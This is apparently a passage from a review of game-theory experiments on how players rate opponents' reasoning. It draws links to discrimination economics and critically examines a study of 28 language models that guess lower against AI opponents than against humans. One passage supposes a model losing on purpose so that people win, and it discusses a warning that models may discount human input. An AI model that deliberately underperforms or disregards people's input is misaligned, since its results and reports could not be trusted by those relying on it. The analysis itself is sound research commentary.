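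A guess of 16.2 against seven graduate students makes sense for someone who expects them to average about 25. Agranov and colleagues give this expectation as 14.8 in one place and 24.3 in another, but only 24.3 fits the guess. They also report that the undergraduates were mistaken about what the graduate students had chosen. So the undergraduates responded to the opponent label in a sensible direction but by the wrong amount, and language models may do the same.

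### When the opponent is the better reasoner

The standard level-k and cognitive hierarchy models cannot represent a player who expects an opponent to think further ahead than they do, because every player in these models expects others to be at lower levels. Agranov and colleagues handle this by assuming that each undergraduate believes the graduate students are one level above them. A level-2 student then expects the graduate students to guess about 15 and answers with about 10, which takes just one extra step of reasoning.

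Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, make a different prediction. In their theory, a player keeps reasoning for as long as the next step is worth the mental effort. Let c(k) be the cost of the k-th step for this player and v(k) its value, which depends only on the payoffs of the game. The player stops at the first k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

Alaoui and Penta call this stopping point the player's cognitive bound. They assume only that people behave as if they had done the calculation, not that they actually do it. Higher stakes raise v, so they can lead the same person to reason through more steps.

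The bound limits what the player can do, and the player's beliefs determine how much of it gets used. If b is the bound and the player expects the opponent to act at level j, the player acts at level

min(b, j + 1).

Someone who can take only two steps of reasoning therefore also guesses 22 against the graduate students, whereas under Agranov and colleagues' modification that person would guess about 10.

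Alaoui and Penta tested their theory on a modified version of Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game, where asking for exactly one less than the opponent earns a bonus. The modification gives players 10 extra tokens if they ask for the same amount. This makes 11 the best answer to 11, so the chain of undercutting stops there instead of returning to 20. A player who can reason at most three steps asks for 18 against an opponent who is likely to ask for 19, and for 17 against one who is likely to ask for 18. The player still asks for 17 against an opponent who reasons further. A player who asks for 17 can therefore take at least three steps, and may be able to take more.

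*Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) reports results for 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Half the students played under a label for their field of study, "humanities" or "math and sciences". The other half first took a test of strategic reasoning and then played under the label "high" or "low". All the students knew their own label and their opponent's, and received no feedback until the end.

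Both groups of students asked for lower amounts against the math and high-scoring students than against the humanities and low-scoring students. They therefore acted as if the math and high-scoring students reasoned further, although they knew only a one-word label for each opponent. When Alaoui and Penta raised the bonus from 20 tokens to 80, both groups asked for less against every kind of opponent.

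In one version of the game, each student played against a number that someone from the other group had chosen when playing another member of that group. Math and high-scoring students asked for higher amounts in this version than when they played the other group directly. Apparently they expected students in the other group to think harder against them than against each other, and adjusted their requests.

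### Teaching one player and not the other

Labels change what a player believes. To test whether ability also limits players, Alaoui and Penta changed what the players understood but not their opponents. They gave 80 of the students a short lesson in game theory, which explained how the chain of best responses leads infinitely sophisticated players to ask for 11. The lesson did not cover how people actually play. The students then played again, against opponents who had not had the lesson.

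The lesson should lower a student's request if they had stopped at 17 because they couldn't see any further, but it gives them no reason to change if they had stopped there because the opponent seemed likely to ask for 18. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta call this the tutorial method in the published version of the study (2020).

| Student's group | Opponent's group | Change in the amount requested after the lesson |
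|---|---|---|
| Math or high-scoring | Math or high-scoring | −0.71 |
| Math or high-scoring | Humanities or low-scoring | No significant change |
| Humanities or low-scoring | Humanities or low-scoring | −0.85 |
| Humanities or low-scoring | Math or high-scoring | −1.92 |

The lesson made the biggest difference to students who faced opponents they considered better than themselves, and no clear difference to students who faced opponents they considered worse. The rule min(b, j + 1) predicts this, because more understanding changes a player's choice only if the player is already using every step of reasoning they can work out. Players who consider their opponent worse use fewer steps than they could.

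A lesson that ends at 11 might move people's requests towards 11 even if they learned nothing from it. But that effect should have appeared in all four comparisons, and it is hard to find among the math and high-scoring students who faced the other group. Even among students whose opponents had also had the lesson, only about half asked for 11.

The results after the lesson also suggest that at least one group misjudged its opponents. All these students had now heard the same explanation of the game, so differences in their requests should mostly reflect differences in belief. Yet the humanities and low-scoring students treated math and high-scoring opponents as more sophisticated than the math and high-scoring students themselves did. The math and high-scoring students also treated the other group as less sophisticated than that group treated itself. Because the two groups had different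 expectations about the same opponents, they cannot both have been right. The evidence is modest, with one difference significant at the 5% level and the other only at the 10% level, and it doesn't show which group was mistaken.

### Skill and experience

Georganas, Healy and Weber had each subject play against a randomly chosen opponent, the highest scorer on a quiz of strategic intelligence, and the lowest scorer. According to Agranov and colleagues, some of these subjects changed their choices against the highest scorer, but neither a subject's own quiz score nor their level predicted who would.

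Gill and Prowse (2016) followed players of different cognitive ability in a game with feedback. According to Alaoui and Penta, the study found that IQ significantly affected how fast people learned but not their first responses. Gill and Rosokha list the same study among work that links cognitive ability to higher levels of reasoning. The two descriptions are compatible if ability matters mostly after the first round, when players can watch what others do and revise bad expectations. In that case, a clever person's first guess about what others will do would not necessarily be a good one.

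Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had chess players and students play the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass and let the pot grow. A player who reasons backward from the last move should take the money immediately. Agranov and colleagues describe the finding as play converging to the equilibrium at different speeds, depending on the abilities of the players who face each other.

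The centipede game is a less clean test of attributed rationality than the guessing game, because different beliefs about the opponent can lead to the same move. A player might pass because the opponent seems unlikely to reason backward, or because the opponent seems generous and likely to pass in return.

### One number for the player and another for the opponent

In these experiments, people play differently when their opponent changes, which shows that beliefs affect play. To measure whether people rate their opponents too low, a model needs a separate parameter for that rating. Weizsäcker (2003), in *Ignoring the rationality of others*, built such a model from quantal response, a noisy form of best response in which lambda measures how reliably a player picks the better option.

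Each player in Weizsäcker's model has two lambdas. One is the precision of the player's own choices, and the other is the precision the player attributes to the opponent, which may be wrong. The player works out how an opponent with the attributed precision would choose, calculates the expected payoff of each option against that opponent, and then picks an option with noise set by the precision of their own choices.

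Several familiar models are special cases. If the attributed precision equals the opponent's real precision, the result is quantal response equilibrium. If the attributed precision is zero, the player assumes the opponent chooses at random. A very precise player who assumes this is a level-1 player.

A small invented game shows how choices can reveal both numbers. The opponent chooses Left or Right, and Left always gives the opponent one unit more. The player chooses Up or Down. Up gives the player 10 if the opponent goes Left and nothing otherwise, while Down always gives 8. An opponent with a precision of 3 goes Left 95% of the time, so Up is worth about 9.5 on average and is the better choice. A player who thinks the opponent's precision is only 1 expects Left 73% of the time, values Up at 7.3, and prefers Down.

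| Player's own precision | Precision attributed to the opponent | Chance that the player chooses Down |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 53% |

A player who is only careless may choose Down fairly often, but never more than half the time, because noise only pushes choices towards even odds. If a clear majority of people choose Down, carelessness can't explain it, and they are playing as if the opponent were less reliable than the opponent really is. With enough games of different structures, a researcher can use choices alone to estimate both a player's own precision and the precision the player attributes to the opponent.

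Weizsäcker fitted two versions of the model to three sets of experimental data from two-person games, letting both precisions differ between people. On average, the subjects played as if they significantly underestimated their opponents' rationality.

This finding about how people treat other people is the closest precedent in human research for Kim's conclusion about language models. But it describes how people played rather than what they thought. Someone who never looks at the opponent's payoffs will also appear to attribute a low precision to the opponent, even if they have no opinion of the opponent.

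### People do not always act on their beliefs

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 two-person games with three options for each player, and also state how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each one. If people play badly because they underrate others, their stated beliefs should be as naive as their play.

People's stated beliefs about their opponents showed deeper strategic thinking than their own actions did. According to the 2004 version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, people failed to best respond to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games, and seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when predicting than when playing. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker could reject consistency between beliefs and actions even after allowing for noise. Asking for beliefs had little effect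 on how people played, so it probably didn't cause the mismatch.

This is a rival explanation for Weizsäcker's earlier result. People may have reasonable beliefs about their opponents, and be able to report them when asked, but fail to use them when deciding how to play. They would then play as if they underrated their opponents without actually underrating them.

Players often fail to act on their beliefs about others, even when an experiment is designed to make this easy. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) had 100 Nottingham students play eight games. In each game, the students first ranked all the possible outcomes and predicted how ten people in the opposing role would choose. They then picked a move with their rankings and predictions still on the screen. Only 54% of the moves were best responses, compared with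 the 33% expected from picking at random among three options.

Some of those students may have cared about the other player's earnings, so a move that looked like a mistake might not have been one. Using each student's own ranking of the outcomes instead of the money raised the figure only to 57%. Students also made fewer non-optimal choices when those choices cost more, as quantal response predicts. A control group that skipped the ranking and prediction tasks played much the same way.

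The size of the gap depends on the games. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found that 67.2% of actions were best responses to stated beliefs in ten games that also had three options per player. In the same games, 70.2% of actions matched the equilibrium. So people can act on their beliefs reasonably often, and the failure rate is not always close to half.

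Stated beliefs can also be biased, and Bauer and Wolff (2018) found that the bias changes with the wording of the question. People who think about what everybody else is doing tend to assume that others are like themselves, while people who think about their particular opponent tend to fit the belief to the move they have already chosen. If beliefs can come from moves in this way, a match between a player's belief and move is weak evidence that the belief caused the move. Bauer and Wolff suspect that no method of asking produces unbiased beliefs.

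Of the 72 students who guessed against ChatGPT and Claude in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, 59 found a winning guess when the screen displayed the numbers of eight opponents. The students also had to predict what the others in the room had chosen in a two-player game, and only 17 had made a guess that was plausibly consistent with their own predictions. The second test is harder, because most people miss the logic of the two-player game. Still, a large majority could calculate a winning answer to known numbers, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

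A low attributed precision therefore summarizes how a person plays. Inferring what that person thinks of others requires separate evidence about beliefs, preferably from more than one way of asking.

### Students against two chatbots

In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against the two chatbots, but individual students varied widely. Half guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18.2 points on average, while 37.7% guessed higher, by 7.3 points.

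Much of the difference comes from guesses of 0, which made up 4.2% of guesses against students and 15.3% against the chatbots. Without the zeros, the average guess was 30.5 against students and 27.2 against the chatbots. Besides the six students who expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0, four expected everyone to cooperate by choosing 0 and sharing the prize, and one expected the chatbots to cooperate at least with each other.

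Some of the drop may be due to practice. Every student played against people first, and guesses tend to fall as people think about the game for longer, even without feedback. In three of the four sessions, students had already worked through several versions of the game before making the relevant guess against people. In those sessions, the drop was only 4.1 points and no longer statistically significant. Students still guessed zero more often against the chatbots (16.7% compared with 5.6%), but that difference was not significant at the 5% level either.

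Barak and Costa-Gomes classified a sixth of the students as having high strategic reasoning ability, and this group made more than a third of the zero guesses against the chatbots. The classification was based on whether students found 0 in a two-player game, could respond correctly to known numbers and acted consistently with their own predictions. A player has to understand the reasoning that leads to 0 before expecting anyone else to follow it, so it is not surprising that these students were more inclined to expect it of the chatbots. Their belief was false, because both chatbots had picked 50.

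A little algebra shows why this mistake cost them nothing. If a student guesses x and both chatbots guess 50, the average is (x + 100)/3 and the target is 2(x + 100)/9. The student wins if the target is below the halfway point between x and 50:

2(x + 100)/9 < (x + 50)/2.

Multiplying both sides by 18 gives 4x + 400 < 9x + 450, which is true for every x ≥ 0, so every guess below 50 wins. A student who guessed 0 faced a target of 22.2 and missed it by 22.2 points, but still beat the chatbots, which missed it by 27.8. A guess of 28.6 would have hit the target exactly. The students' average guess against each other, made before anyone mentioned chatbots, was almost the same, and it was closer to 28.6 than their average guess against the chatbots.

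The students' winnings therefore don't show how well they understood their opponents. The opposite mistake would have reduced their winnings. If both chatbots had guessed 0 and a student had expected them to guess 50, any guess above 0 would have lost.

In a group of three, a guess of 0 wins outright if the other two players choose the same positive number, and shares the prize if they both choose 0. A student who thought that two chatbots would probably give the same answer could therefore safely guess 0 without any view on how well they reason. The guesses alone don't show what the students believed, but their stated reasons show that at least six of the eleven expected the chatbots to work out the equilibrium.

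## Accurate beliefs, mistaken beliefs and preferences: what would count as bias

The students who guessed 0 because they expected ChatGPT and Claude to work out the equilibrium were mistaken about the chatbots, which both guessed 50. A student who correctly expected 50 and then guessed 60 would have lost through bad play, and one who wanted the chatbots to win might have guessed 100 on purpose. Only the students who expected 0 misjudged their opponents, so a definition of bias has to separate a player's beliefs from how the player acts on them.

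### Calibration, accuracy and best response

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Nobody can check calibration from a single forecast, or from a guess of 20, which has no probability attached.

A player's belief error is the distance between the average choice they expect from a group and the group's actual average. A player who expects students to average 30 when they average 36.7 has a belief error of 6.7 points. Best responding is a separate skill, which is making the best choice given a belief, whether or not the belief is accurate.

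A player can have any one of these without the others. For example, a player might know what many different groups have guessed but never know which group is in the room, and so always give the same wide spread of probabilities, centered on about 30. Over many groups, outcomes would occur as often as the player predicted, so the player is calibrated. But the expectation of 30 is 7 points too high for the Caltech students, who averaged 23.

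Another player might be certain that every class of students will average between 36 and 37. This is accurate for Nagel's students taken together, but the certainty is badly calibrated because the averages in her four sessions ranged from 32.9 to 39.7. Either player could still choose badly by guessing the expected average instead of two-thirds of it. Someone who guesses 0 because they wrongly expect everybody else to do so has best responded to their belief but will lose.

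### The warranted difference

Let a_H be a player's guess against humans and a_M the same player's guess against machines. Let b_H and b_M be the best responses to how each group really plays. The warranted difference is b_H − b_M, the gap that a player with full knowledge of both groups would show. Subtracting it from the observed gap leaves an excess, and rearranging the terms shows where the excess comes from:

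(a_H − a_M) − (b_H − b_M) = (a_H − b_H) − (a_M − b_M).

The right-hand side is the error against humans minus the error against machines. A positive error means the player guessed too high, as if the group reasoned less than it does, and a negative error means the player overrated the group's reasoning.

Suppose a large crowd of humans averages 30 and a large crowd of machines averages 15, so the best guess is 20 against the humans and 10 against the machines. The warranted difference is then 10.

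| Player | Guess against humans | Guess against machines | Error against humans | Error against machines | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrates humans | 30 | 10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Overrates machines | 20 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Overrates both equally | 14 | 4 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Ignores the label | 15 | 15 | −5 | +5 | −10 |

The player who overrates machines guesses 20 against people and 0 against machines, like a typical model in Kim's study. In this invented case the guess about people is exactly right, so the whole excess comes from expecting too much of machines. The player who overrates both groups shows no excess but misses both targets by 6 points. The player who ignores the label makes two errors, because it assumes that two different groups play alike.

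The machines' real guesses therefore matter as much as the humans'. If the machines all guess 0, then b_M is 0, and nobody can overrate them because no guess can be lower. Any positive excess must then come from guessing too high against humans.

An error in a guess need not be an error of belief. Write r for the best response to whatever the player believes. Then

a − b = (r − b) + (a − r).

The part r − b comes from the belief. In a large crowd it is two-thirds of the belief error, so a player who expects 45 from people who average 30 aims 10 points too high. The part a − r is whatever the belief does not explain. It may be a slip or a preference bias, which means treating a group better or worse for its own sake, with beliefs about its behavior held fixed. A habit that moves both guesses by the same amount, such as always adding a point to be safe, does not affect the excess.

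### Employers who behave alike for different reasons

Economists meet the same problem when an employer treats two groups of workers differently. Gary Becker (1957) attributed this to a taste for discrimination, meaning that some employers dislike a group and will give up money to avoid it. Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) described statistical discrimination, in which an employer who cannot observe a worker's ability relies on the true average of the worker's group. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, add the case where the employer's belief about the group average is wrong. They reserve "discrimination" for behavior and use "partiality" for the beliefs or preferences that produce it.

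Their model shows why behavior alone cannot reveal the source. An employer sees an applicant's test score and knows that scores are imperfect, so the employer estimates the applicant's productivity by combining the score with what they believe is the group's average. In Bohren and colleagues' illustrations, the estimate is 0.8 times the score plus 0.2 times the believed average. The employer hires anyone whose estimate reaches a threshold, and an employer who dislikes a group sets a higher threshold for it.

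The employers believe that workers from group M average 5, and the threshold is 6, so an applicant from that group needs a score of 6.25. Group F actually averages 4.5, and its members need a score of 6.75 from every employer in the table.

| Employer | Believed average of group F | Threshold for group F | Score that group F needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the groups are equal, dislikes F | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
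| Knows the true average, dislikes F somewhat less | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 |
| Has no dislike, badly underrates F | 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 |

An employer with accurate beliefs and no dislike would demand 6.375, so accurate beliefs justify a difference of 0.125 between the groups. The observed difference is 0.5. A researcher who knows the true averages can tell that accurate statistical discrimination does not explain the remaining 0.375, but cannot tell whether it comes from dislike, mistaken beliefs or both.

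Researchers have usually assumed that beliefs are accurate and attributed any discrimination those beliefs don't explain to preferences. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018, and found that only seven tested for inaccurate beliefs.

Their experiment shows how misleading the assumption can be. Workers recruited online in the United States and India answered 50 math questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw 20 worker profiles and offered a wage for every one. An employer who hired a worker earned one cent per correct answer, minus the wage, so a one-point gap in scores was worth one cent. The employers also estimated each group's average score.

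| Comparison | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap in real scores (points) | Gap that employers believed in (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian minus American workers | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |

The employers seem prejudiced against Americans when their offers are compared with the real scores, because they offered Americans less than Indians although both groups did about equally well. That prejudice disappears when the offers are compared with the employers' beliefs, because they thought the Indians had done much better. The employers also offered women less than men, but the real scores would have warranted a gap three times as large, so the usual method finds a prejudice against men. Most of that supposed prejudice also disappears after accounting for the employers' low estimate of the gap in scores.

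Bohren and colleagues then told the employers the true averages and had them make ten more offers. The premium for Indian workers fell by half. The gap between men and women grew by 0.64 cents, although the evidence for that change is weaker. Correcting people's mistaken beliefs can evidently lead them to treat two groups more differently, if they had underestimated a real difference between the groups.

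The employers stated their beliefs after making their first offers, so some may have invented beliefs to fit those offers. Paying half of them for accuracy did not change the answers, which is evidence against deliberate misreporting. The beliefs explain the average gaps far better than they explain individual employers' offers, which correlated only weakly with their beliefs (between 0.10 and 0.15).

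### Games that separate distrust from dislike

Researchers can also separate beliefs from preferences without asking about beliefs, by having people play two games, only one of which requires a prediction. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) did this with Jewish Israeli students in *Discrimination in a Segmented Society*. The players saw each other's surnames, which were typical of either Ashkenazic or Eastern origin (Anderson, Fryer and Holt, 2005, *Discrimination*).

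In the trust game, one player can pass some or all of a sum of money to a partner. The experimenter increases whatever the player passes, and the partner decides how much to return. Players passed less to men of Eastern origin. They may have expected those men to return little, or they may simply have wanted them to have less.

The dictator game removes the first possibility. One player divides a sum, and the other receives a share and returns nothing. A player who wants a group to have less should give it less here too. The players' divisions did not depend on the partner's origin, so Fershtman and Gneezy attributed the distrust to a mistaken stereotype rather than a taste for discrimination. In a third game, in which the partner can reject a proposed split and leave both with nothing, another stereotype reversed the discrimination. Players can evidently treat the same group worse in one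 game and better in another without any change in how much they like it.

A player may distrust a partner and still think them clever. Feldman, Kricheli-Katz and Porat (2026), in *Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?*, therefore used a separate game to measure beliefs about competence and intelligence, alongside a dictator game, a trust game and a donation game, in a large random sample of Jewish Israelis. The competence game is the closest of these to the guessing game, where a player's beliefs about how rational the others are matter a great deal and honesty hardly matters.

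A difference in how a player treats two groups also doesn't show whether the player favors one or is hostile to the other. Becker called favoring a group nepotism and thought that data could not distinguish it from hostility to the other group. In *Discrimination and Nepotism*, Fershtman, Gneezy and Verboven (2002) distinguished the two by adding partners whose group the player did not know. In Belgium, French-speaking and Flemish students trusted an anonymous partner as much as one of their own and trusted the other group less, which is discrimination against that group. Ultra-Orthodox students in Israel showed nepotism, treating an anonymous partner like a secular one and favoring their own group.

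An anonymous partner is a useful baseline only if players don't assume which group the partner belongs to. The ultra-Orthodox are about 9% of Israel's Jewish population, so ultra-Orthodox students could reasonably have taken an anonymous partner to be secular. Fershtman and colleagues ran a second version in which they told the students that the partner had a 50% chance of being secular, and the favoritism remained. A language model given no opponent label might likewise treat its opponent as human.

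### Exaggeration with some truth in it

People can correctly believe that two groups differ but misjudge by how much. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) attributes this error to people thinking first of traits that are relatively more common in one group than in the comparison group, even if they are rare in both. For example, people picture Florida residents as elderly because the share of over-65s is higher there than in the rest of the United States, but only about 17% of Floridians are over 65.

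In the model, a trait t is representative of group G, compared with another group, if the ratio

P(t given G) / P(t given the other group)

is high. The believed share of each trait is its true share, weighted upwards if this ratio is high and downwards if it is low. If higher values of some quantity are steadily more typical of one group, the model predicts that people will place that group's average too high and the other group's average too low. The belief gets the direction right and the distance wrong, on both sides.

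An invented example shows what this could do in the guessing game. Suppose everyone guesses either 30 or 0, and 10% of humans and 40% of machines guess 0. The true average is 27 for humans and 18 for machines, so in a large crowd the best guess is 18 against humans and 12 against machines. Now suppose a player uses a simple version of the model, weighting each guess's true share in one group by how common it is there relative to the other group. A guess of 0 is four times as common among machines as among humans, so the player comes to believe that 80% of machines and only about 2% of humans guess 0.

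| Opponents | True average | Believed average | Best guess | Player's guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 27 | 29.5 | 18 | 19.6 | +1.6 |
| Machines | 18 | 6 | 12 | 4 | −8 |

The observed gap is 15.6 points, but only 6 are warranted. Most of the excess comes from the machines, because the rare and striking guess of 0 distinguishes them from humans.

The comparison can also affect what the player believes about humans. In a laboratory test, Bordalo and colleagues kept one group of everyday objects the same and replaced the group next to it. People's estimates shifted towards whatever now set the first group apart. A player who compares humans with machines could therefore form a lower estimate of human reasoning than one who thinks only about humans.

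Beliefs about groups are not always exaggerated. Bordalo and colleagues found exaggeration in Americans' beliefs about Democrats and Republicans, but they also cite many studies in which beliefs about race and gender were roughly accurate. They quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate."

Language models have shown the same tendency in politics. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 to place the two American parties on survey scales for issues like health insurance. They compared the answers with where party supporters placed themselves and with where human respondents placed the parties. The models usually got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size, more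 than the human respondents did. Prompts that warned about the error reduced it but did not eliminate it. These models are now several generations old, and the study concerned party positions rather than guesses in a game, so it shows only that a language model can be right that two groups differ while exaggerating how much.

### Hard cases

A model that expects every group of people to average 37 has no belief error against a class of students who do, but only by luck. Against the *Financial Times* readers, who averaged 18.9, the same expectation would be 18 points too high. Two mistakes can also cancel out. A model that expects the students to average 48 and wrongly aims for half of that guesses 24, which is about the best choice. Bohren and colleagues warn of a similar problem with employers. Their exaggerated beliefs about a group may go unnoticed at hiring because they also favor the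 group there, but those beliefs then hold its members back at promotion. A good guess against one group is therefore weak evidence of a sound belief, and a player who understands people should also adjust the guess for different groups.

A guess of 24 suits ordinary students, but it is about 11 points too high against game theorists, who averaged 19.1. A player who guesses 24 against game theorists has ignored the evidence if the player knows who they are, but has not misused it if the player knows only that they are human.

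This distinction fits the standard economic definition. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) defines statistical discrimination at the level of individuals as drawing different conclusions about two people who have shown the same evidence, because they belong to different groups. In the hiring model, the group average should count for less as evidence about the person builds up. Its weight is 20% after one test score, 11% after two and about 2% after ten. An AI model should therefore predict nearly the same play from a human and a machine with the same long record, unless such a record is a less reliable guide for one of them. If it keeps guessing high against a human who has chosen 0 in ten earlier games, it is wrong about that human, even if it is accurate about humans in general.

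Caution can also look like a low opinion of a group. The employers in the hiring experiment could lose money on a bad worker, and Bohren and colleagues suggest that risk aversion is one reason the employers' estimates were low for every group. If one group's performance had been harder to predict, cautious employers would have offered that group less, even without disliking it or underestimating its average performance.

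Risk aversion matters little in the guessing game, because a player either wins the prize or does not. Uncertainty still matters, because the best choice may be the most likely target rather than the average one. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the humans are students, with a target of 25, and a 25% chance that they are experts, with a target of 13. If many rivals guess close to the actual target, the best choice is 25. Over many games, a player who chooses 25 is 12 points too high a quarter of the time and exactly right otherwise, an average error of +3. The player seems to underrate people slightly, even though the player's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and the choice is the best available. A small average error is therefore not enough to show a mistaken belief.

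A model might also lose on purpose so that people win. It could expect students to average 36.7, know that its best guess is about 24, and guess 40 to let them win. A low opinion of human reasoning could produce the same 16-point error, but this model's belief error is zero. By the definition above, this is a preference bias in people's favor, which corresponds to Becker's nepotism. Bohren and colleagues make a related point that when employers narrow a pay gap out of fairness, economists would attribute the behavior to taste, but it would be wrong to call it animus. For language models, the relevant evidence of such preferences is how they treat human interests when they have nothing to predict.

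Lastly, a model may guess 22 because accounts of the guessing game in its training text give 22 as a typical human answer. It would then be repeating a finding, perhaps without any expectation of its own. The definitions still apply, because they need only the expectation that would justify the guess. But that expectation would carry over less well to other versions of the game. Against Nagel's students with p at one-half, a player who repeated 22 would guess more than 8 points too high. A model that adjusts correctly to such changes has something that works like a belief about people, whatever its origin.

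### Group averages and individuals

Some people would object to using even accurate group averages. They would argue that people are entitled to be judged on what they have done, not on the average of a group they did not choose to join. Anyone who relies on averages will misjudge the members who differ from the average. The average may also result from earlier treatment. Anderson and colleagues describe models in which workers who expect discrimination invest less in their skills, so employers then observe a real difference and take it as confirmation of their beliefs.

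Many societies accept part of this argument. As Fershtman and colleagues note, most do not let health insurers set prices by ethnic origin, though they let car insurers use a driver's age. They give up useful information because they consider some uses of it unfair.

Even people who use group averages themselves object strongly when others do. Cao and colleagues (2019) found that people who correctly judged a surgeon more likely to be a man then rated someone else who made the same judgment as unintelligent and immoral. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models combined the probabilities about as well as people did, and both condemned a person who did the same more harshly than the human participants had. So a model's disapproval of judging people by their group is poor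 evidence that it doesn't do this itself.

One reply is that, in the guessing game with a large crowd, the player only has to predict what the humans will choose on average. The player passes no judgment on any one of them, and is the one who does worse if the prediction is bad. There is also no neutral way to play, because a player who knows only that the opponents are human still has to expect something of them. Expecting the same as from machines means applying the machines' average to people. In the earlier example, the player who ignored the label was wrong about both groups.

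The defence that a model is right about people on average is much weaker when it faces a single opponent who has shown how well they reason. It is weaker still outside games, where the person judged may be harmed. A model that disregards a doctor's advice because most people know little medicine is right about most people, but it may still treat the doctor unfairly, especially if it could have checked her qualifications.

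## The study of 28 language models told they face humans or AIs

In October 2025, Kim put one question about the guessing game to 28 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt gave the rules, with two-thirds as the fraction, told the model "you're playing against humans", and asked how it would approach its guess strategically to have the best chance of winning. Two other versions replaced "humans" with "other AI models" and "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for a total of 4,200 answers. Every prompt asked for the reasoning before the guess, so that the model would work through the problem before choosing a number. Kim gave models that can reason at length the largest reasoning allowance available.

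Kim sorted the models by their median guesses because a model's 50 answers often split between 0 and some higher number, and an average would be close to neither. Kim then ran a permutation test on each model's gap in guesses between labels, shuffling the labels among the guesses thousands of times and counting how often this produced a gap as large as the real one.

Twelve models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median guess of 0 under both AI labels and guessed significantly higher against humans. Another nine guessed lower against AIs than against humans, but not as low as 0. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had medians of 19 against humans, 8 against other AIs and 7.75 against AIs like itself. Kim counts these 21 models as telling their opponents apart. The other seven include GPT-4.1 nano, whose median was 0 under every label, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose median was 50 under every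 label. ChatGPT 3.5 also chose 50 in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment.

| Opponent label | Median guess, 21 models | Average guess, 21 models | Average guess, all 28 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Other AI models | 0 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| AI models like you | 0 | 3.1 | 7.5 |

The averages in the table come from the model-by-model results in Kim's appendix and give every model equal weight. (Kim's own summary of the 21 models has slightly different averages, including 5.4 against other AIs.)

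### Self-awareness and the ranking

Kim's main subject is self-awareness, defined as the ability to adjust strategy to the type of opponent. By this definition, 21 of the 28 models are self-aware. Kim says this is a claim about behavior, not consciousness. In November 2025, the economics blog *Marginal Revolution* posted the abstract with a comment that disagreed with the term "self-aware" but called the results interesting.

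The objection to the term is a good one, because a model can treat humans and AIs differently without representing itself. Undergraduates who guess lower against economics graduate students than against their classmates need a view about graduate students, but not about themselves. Only the label "like you" refers to the model, and 13 of the 21 models had the same median guess under that label as under "other AI models".

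Kim also interprets the guesses as a ranking, with the model itself first, other AIs second and humans last. Of the 28 models, 23 guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans. This is a better measure of agreement than the result for the 21 models classed as self-aware, all of which guessed lower against AIs, because a model had to do so to be put in that group. One of the two extra models is Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose median guesses were 16 against humans, 10 against other AIs and 10.5 against AIs like itself. It was classed as lacking self-awareness because its median was half a point higher against AIs like itself than against other AIs.

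The evidence for the top of the ranking is weaker. The median guess was lower for "like you" than for "other AI models" in 8 of the 21 models, and the average difference between the medians was 1.15 points. The average guess was lower in 20 of the 21, so the effect is consistent, but it is small compared with the gap between guesses against humans and guesses against AIs.

### From a higher guess to a low opinion of people

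To get from these guesses to Kim's conclusion about "human inferiority", and to the warning that models may discount human input or dominate decisions, takes several steps:

1. The models guess higher when they read that their opponents are humans.
2. They do so because they expect humans to guess higher.
3. They expect this because they rate human reasoning below AI reasoning.
4. Their rating of human reasoning is too low.
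5. The same rating will affect how they treat what people tell them.

The models clearly guessed higher against humans, at least with these prompts. This plausibly reflects what they expected of humans, but Kim never asked them what average they expected. Language models, like people, can make moves that don't fit their stated beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' moves in small repeated games with the best responses to the beliefs they had stated. Following those beliefs would have raised the expected payoff in 8.5% of trials with two possible moves and 28.1% of trials with three. The guessing game has about a hundred, so mismatches may be more common there. However, the paper suggests that writing out the reasoning first helps to reduce the mismatch, and Kim's prompts required this. Kim also published the reasoning behind all 4,200 answers, so readers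 can search it for the averages that the models predicted.

The inference from a model's expected guess to its rating of human reasoning is weaker. A model could judge every human capable of reaching 0 and still expect an average of 30, because people can't be sure the others will guess 0. It might expect AIs to guess 0 for a reason that has little to do with ability, for example because models trained on similar text are likely to have learned the same answer and to give it. In both cases the model would be right to guess higher against humans, without rating their intelligence lower.

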